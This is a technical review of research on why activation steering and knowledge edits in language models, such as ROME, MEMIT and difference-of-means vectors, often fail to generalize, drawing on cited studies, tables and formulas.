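The claim that layer-by-layer fitting causes poor generalization combines two ideas. The first, layer conflict, is that edits at different layers are mismatched because each was fitted without accounting for some effects of the others. The second, local loss, is that the fit measures errors at the edited layer, so an edit can have low error there and still have the wrong effect on the output.

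Layer conflict and a local loss don't always occur together. LinEAS fits its layers jointly, which should prevent layer conflict, but its loss doesn't measure anything past the edited layers. Fine-tuning a single layer has neither problem, because only one layer changes and the loss is computed at the output.

Neither problem necessarily causes a failure to generalize, because edits that conflict or aim for the wrong activation should also do badly on the inputs used for fitting. These problems can explain an edit that works on those inputs but not on others only if the errors roughly cancel on the fitting data but not elsewhere. This happened in the two-layer example when the slope of layer 2 changed.

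Edits to a single layer are a useful test, because there is no second edit for them to conflict with.

### Steering at one layer

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested difference-of-means steering on 40 datasets, mostly about a model's personality and attitudes. Each question has two answers, one of which shows the target behaviour. They added the vector at one layer with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the gap between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Steerability is the slope of this gap against the multiplier, and a negative slope means steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

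Steerability varied widely within each dataset, and in several datasets it was negative for almost half the questions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a later replication on 36 datasets, found that steering moved about a third of all answers the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. In both studies the test questions came from the same datasets as the fitting questions, so the vectors failed even on familiar kinds of input.

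Datasets that were easy to steer mostly stayed easy when Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The rank correlation between steerability with and without these instructions was 0.89 for Llama-2-7B and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B, although the effects were weaker on average with them. Vectors tended to transfer less well when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings. This is a drawback because steering is often used to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

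Results can also vary between models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and task vectors, which compress examples of a task, such as pairs of antonyms, into a single vector. They tried every layer, then applied each vector at just one, in up to 36 models. Performance varied greatly, and many models showed no improvement.

Layer conflict can't explain any of these failures. It may still add to the problems of edits made at several layers, and the LinEAS maps combined better than the Linear-AcT maps.

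Local estimation could still contribute to the failures, because a difference of means uses no information about later layers. To first order, adding a vector v changes the logit gap on input i by v·gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the gap with respect to the edited activation, so the effect reverses on any input where v and gᵢ are more than 90 degrees apart.

Suppose the gradient gᵢ is (1, 1) for two thirds of the inputs and (−1, 1) for the rest, and the difference of means gives v = (1, 0). Steering then raises the gap by 1 on two thirds of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the others. A loss at the output would instead favour the direction of the average gradient, (0.33, 1). A vector of length 1 in that direction raises the gap on every input, by 1.26 on two thirds of them and by 0.63 on the rest. But if the gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), any constant vector that helps one group hurts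 the other, whichever loss is used to fit it.

Both situations may occur in real models. In the grid world of Poupart et al., gradients from the output worked where a difference of means did almost nothing. Tan et al. and Braun et al. used only differences of means, so we can't infer from their results how many reversals an output loss would remove.

### Problems in the fitting data

Another explanation is that the fitting examples don't define one clear direction, or define the wrong one. Tan and colleagues found signs of this. Although they had balanced the datasets so that A and B were the desired answer equally often, steering worked better toward B in one dataset and toward A in another. In some datasets, the answer's letter, or whether it was "Yes" or "No", accounted for much of the variation between questions in how well steering worked.

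Datasets that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The two models have different layers downstream of the edit, so this suggests that the difficulty comes from the data more than from quirks of those layers. However, models trained on similar text may also respond to an edit in similar ways.

Braun and colleagues compared each example's difference vector with the average. When the individual vectors pointed in similar directions, steering had larger effects and fewer reversals. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer had little overlap along the steering direction.

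With 200 to 500 examples, vectors estimated from different samples of the same dataset were almost identical (cosine similarities above 0.99). Random noise from small samples therefore wasn't the main problem in their tests, and more questions of the same kind wouldn't have prevented the reversals. The vectors varied widely with 5 to 30 examples, so noise may matter more in the main LinEAS comparison, which used 32 sentences of each kind.

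The evidence for a link between fitting data and steerability now covers more models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models on 38 datasets. They computed a signal-to-noise ratio from the fitting data at the edited layer:

‖m_b − m_a‖² / (V_a + V_b)

As before, m_a and m_b are the average activations for the undesired and desired answers, and V_a and V_b are the total variances around those averages. The ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, so it accounted for about 58% of the variance in steerability. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer.

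Part of this relationship may follow from how the two quantities are defined. If the vectors keep their natural lengths, a longer vector gives both a steeper slope and a larger value in the ratio's numerator. But the average cosine similarity between the vector and the individual differences, which depends only on direction, did nearly as well, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.82 across the six models.

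Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference and how strongly the steered model showed the trait. This result doesn't directly contradict Bhattarai and Alhanai, because the paper didn't compare the size of the difference with the spread of the activations. It also scored how much of the trait appeared after steering, which partly depends on how much was there before.

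In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that a single direction is often too simple to represent a behaviour. If so, fitting a constant vector jointly, or with a loss at the output, will help only when some direction works for nearly all inputs. An edit that varies with its input, like the gated edits in DSAS, could do better even with a local fit.

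### Facts that don't spread

The most common complaint about model editing is that the model learns the new fact but not its consequences. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits, to measure this. For example, if an edit moves Lionel Messi to a new team, the model should also update the league he plays in. The benchmark tests logical consequences, facts that combine the edit with another fact, and other names for the same person. It also checks that facts the edit shouldn't affect stay the same.

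Cohen and colleagues tested three popular editing methods on five models, and the methods did poorly on most of these tests. Putting the new fact in the prompt gave the best results, though these also left ample room for improvement. The models could therefore work out some of the fact's consequences when they read it as text, so the edits failed partly because of how they stored the fact.

*MQuAKE* (2023) tested multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine several facts. GPT-J recalled the individual new facts almost perfectly after editing with every method except fine-tuning. Performance on multi-hop questions still fell well below the unedited model's. It improved substantially when the model wrote out its reasoning, which lets it read the intermediate answer as text before looking up the next fact.

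One of the methods, MEND, failed to generalize even though its training loss measures how the edited model behaves. This is evidence that local losses don't fully explain the reported failures.

ROME is an even clearer test, because it edits one layer toward a target derived from the model's output. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) made ROME edits at different depths in GPT-J and asked the model two-hop questions, such as which country the tallest building in the world is in. The edits changed either the first hop, for example by making the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, or the second, for example by moving the Burj Khalifa to Spain. The prompt encouraged the model to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

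| Edited layers | Rephrased question about an edited first hop % | Two-hop question, first hop edited % | Two-hop question, second hop edited % | Specificity on CounterFact % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

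After first-hop edits at layer 5, the model correctly answered 92.5% of the questions about the edited fact and 90.8% of the questions about the unedited second hop. It therefore answered both correctly in at least 83% of cases, yet it correctly answered only 28.3% of the two-hop questions. Unedited models can also fail to combine facts they can recall separately, so editing may not cause the whole gap.

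Second-hop edits can fail because of timing. To answer the question about the tallest building, the model must first identify it as the Burj Khalifa. If that happens after layer 5, the model has already passed the layer that holds the new fact about the Burj Khalifa's location. He and colleagues call this "hopping too late". A better fit at layer 5 would not help, because the information that should trigger the edit isn't there yet.

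### Two replies about ROME

ROME's failures count against both layer conflict and local loss as explanations, but there are two possible replies. One is that ROME's output loss covers very few prompts. It rewards the new answer to one question, with different random text placed before it, and has no term for rephrased questions or logical consequences. This criticism is reasonable, but it attributes the failures to the choice of prompts rather than to where the loss is measured, and a joint fit on the same prompts would have the same limitation.

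The other reply is that ROME still writes its target into the weights with a local fit. The update formula shows what this costs. If the original prompt produces the key k and a rephrased prompt produces k′, ROME adds the following to the edited layer's output for the rephrased prompt:

r · (kᵀC⁻¹k′)/(kᵀC⁻¹k)

For the original key, the fraction is 1 and the layer adds the whole residual r. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and the two keys have the same length, the fraction is their cosine similarity. If the similarity is 0.6, the rephrased prompt gets 60% of the intended change. He and colleagues suspect that the two keys differ more in deeper layers, which would explain why rephrased questions did so much worse after edits at layer 20.

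The local write can cause some failures to generalize, but including keys from rephrased prompts in the same local fit might fix many of them without using an output loss. The results for LocFT-BF also suggest that an output loss alone isn't enough, because the method still did much worse on rephrased prompts than on edited ones.

Better targets help, as BLUE's gains on rephrased prompts showed. Fitting the facts jointly doesn't remove the problem, since Liu and colleagues' batch-equivalent updates still left a large gap on rephrased CounterFact prompts.

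### Does it matter where the edit goes?

Editing can succeed at layers that don't seem to be where the model stores the fact. He and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that the depth of a ROME edit has little effect on whether it succeeds. He and colleagues got similar results on 100 CounterFact edits: the new answer became more probable than the old one for every edit at layers 5 and 10, for 97% at layer 15 and for 94% at layer 20. Success on rephrased prompts fell much more, from 99.5% at layer 5 to 73.0% at layer 20.

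This suggests that an edit can produce the right answer to its own prompt from a location that the rest of the network doesn't use for related questions. If so, moving the edit should change how well it generalizes even when the fitting method stays the same, as happened in these experiments.

Effects in later layers, which a local loss doesn't measure, don't seem to be the main reason edits fail to generalize. If they were, edits near the output should generalize better, because fewer layers remain to distort them. But performance on rephrased questions got much worse as edits moved deeper. Performance on two-hop questions did improve with depth when the edit changed the second hop, but timing explains that better.

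The last row of the table is nearly a test of layer conflict. He et al. made six ROME edits for the same fact, each on the unedited model, then installed them all together. Each edit is meant to make the whole change, so together they should overshoot severely. Specificity fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's text became much more repetitive. But average accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%.

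That improvement is probably less impressive than it looks. When the edit changes the second hop, the correct two-hop answer is the edited answer, "Spain". A model that outputs "Spain" too readily will get more of these questions right without combining any facts. When the edit changes the first hop, the correct answer is "France", which differs from the edited answer, "Eiffel Tower". Accuracy on these questions fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. So the conflict between layers severely damaged specificity but only modestly reduced the model's ability to combine facts.

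### New facts that cover up old ones

An edit might also fail to spread because the old fact is still in the network. *One Mask to Rule Them All* tested this by setting some of the edited layer's weights to zero. It used 3,000 edits to learn which weights to zero to make the old answer more likely than the new one, then zeroed the weights in the same positions after edits to other facts.

For ROME on GPT-2 XL, removing 10% of the edited layer's weights brought back the old answer in 82% of the new cases. For MEMIT, removing 4.5% of the weights in just one of the edited layers brought it back in 74%. Results on the other two models ranged from 68% to 79%.

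The edits appear to work through attention. The edited layer writes a strong signal, and attention blocks in later layers contribute far more to the new answer than they normally would. Later feed-forward blocks behave much as they did before the edit. Removing the chosen weights eliminates the extra contribution from attention. When those weights were already missing during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

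This is good evidence that the old facts are recoverable, but weaker evidence that all edits share one mechanism, because the new cases covered the same ten kinds of fact as the training cases. Setting weights to zero also removes some of what the layer originally stored, and raised perplexity in several of the models.

Edited models can return to the old fact without any change to their weights. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Xie and colleagues found in a 2025 study that adversarial prompts could make edited models give their original answers. They called this superficial editing and traced it partly to the residual stream at the subject's last token in early layers, and partly to particular attention heads in later layers.

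If edits only cover up old facts, a wider loss may not help, because a loss at the output can be low whether the old knowledge is gone or only blocked. Unlearning has the same problem. ROME may even encourage covering up, because it searches for an activation that makes the new answer very likely. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability was 0.045 for the correct answer before editing and 0.87 for the new answer after editing. An output loss would need to include questions about the consequences of the new fact, or at least about the old fact.

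*One Mask to Rule Them All* argues that suppression explains why edits don't spread to related facts. This is plausible, but the paper's main experiments measure whether the old answer returns, not whether related facts change. Measuring both on the same edits would be a better test.

### Tests that hide failures

Some edits may seem to fail to generalize because they never worked well in the first place. Many studies use teacher forcing, which gives the model the earlier words of the correct answer when it predicts the next one. Given "Massachusetts", for example, a model may predict "Institute of Technology" even if it has no information about where the person in the question works.

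Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, measured this effect in an unedited Llama3-8B-Instruct with 2,000 zsRE questions. The model's answers agreed with the reference answers on only about a third of the questions. Under teacher forcing, its accuracy was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest, so the score hardly depended on whether the model knew the answer.

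Their study is about specificity, but the same test could also exaggerate success on edited facts. *The Mirage of Model Editing* found much weaker results under realistic evaluation than earlier papers reported.

If testing is the problem, a stricter test should lower the scores on edited prompts too, whichever fit produced the edit. If the problem is layer conflict or local loss, the choice of fit should still matter under the stricter test. Researchers therefore need to compare fits on answers that the model generates itself.

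### Recovery during generation

Some steering stops working because the model detects that its text has gone off topic. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models practical questions while steering them toward an unrelated concept at one layer. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by discussing body positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability while the steering was still active.

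Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this way and gave a better answer in 3.8% of its responses. Four smaller models did so in less than 1% of theirs. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.

Reading the off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect the steering itself. When McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of off-topic responses into an unsteered model, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases. In the matched comparison, the steered model restarted in only 2% to 3%.

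It doesn't fully explain why the model stays on topic afterwards. With steering still applied, the continuation scored 30.4 out of 100 for relevance after a passage of ordinary on-topic text and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The correction may remind the model of the topic more clearly, or it may change the activations in a way that counteracts the steering.

This kind of failure should appear only after the model has written some text, so it can't explain reversals in tests that look at a single answer token. Layer conflict and local loss can cause errors from the first token. An output loss would capture recovery only if it covered long passages generated by the model itself. The measured rate of recovery is also low, although McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts and would have missed less obvious recoveries.

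### Changing the answer without changing the computation

Steering may produce the desired answer without putting the network into the state that normally produces it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared the steered and normal states using prompts with ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They made a second version of each prompt by shuffling the answers among the examples so that the task no longer made sense. They then tried to restore the correct behaviour by changing the last token's activation in one layer.

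In both Qwen and Llama, the most direct edit, copying in the exact activation from the correct prompt, produced less than 2% of the improvement that came from copying the activations at that layer and every later one. Function vectors produced 54% of that improvement in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the normal difference between the two prompts' activations. Shrinking them to the normal length removed nearly all of their effect.

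The failed copy is some of the best evidence for the problem with local loss. The edited activation matched its target exactly, so a local loss there would have been zero, yet the output barely changed. One likely reason is that later layers also use the examples at other token positions, which the edit left shuffled. Layer conflict played no part, because only one layer was edited.

The large vectors seem to push the model toward particular words instead of restoring the task. When Shih and colleagues changed which labels stood for the correct answers, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't. In Qwen, a function vector for a different task, scaled to the same length, worked about as well as the intended one, but in Llama only the intended vector had a large effect.

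Shih and colleagues also found an edit that did change the state the model computed from. They trained models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. At one layer, they changed a hidden part of the current state by adding a difference of means, while leaving the written text unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. Comparable edits in random directions succeeded about 2% of the time. When the next move was different, the model's answer changed accordingly.

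This edit came from a simple local fit, although Shih and colleagues used separate data to choose its layer. It generalized to different moves because later layers already used that part of the activation to compute the next state. The training had encouraged the model to keep the state in a convenient place, so ordinary behaviours may be harder to edit this way. The steering comparison is also narrow, with one task and 64 test prompts per model.

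Still, the two experiments lead to a different prediction than the layer-conflict and local-loss explanations do. An edit should generalize when it changes something that later layers use in the normal way, even if the fit is local. Joint fitting or an output loss may help find such an edit, but either could also produce one that strongly pushes the output toward the desired words. To tell which has happened, one can change a later part of the task and check whether the answer changes as it should.
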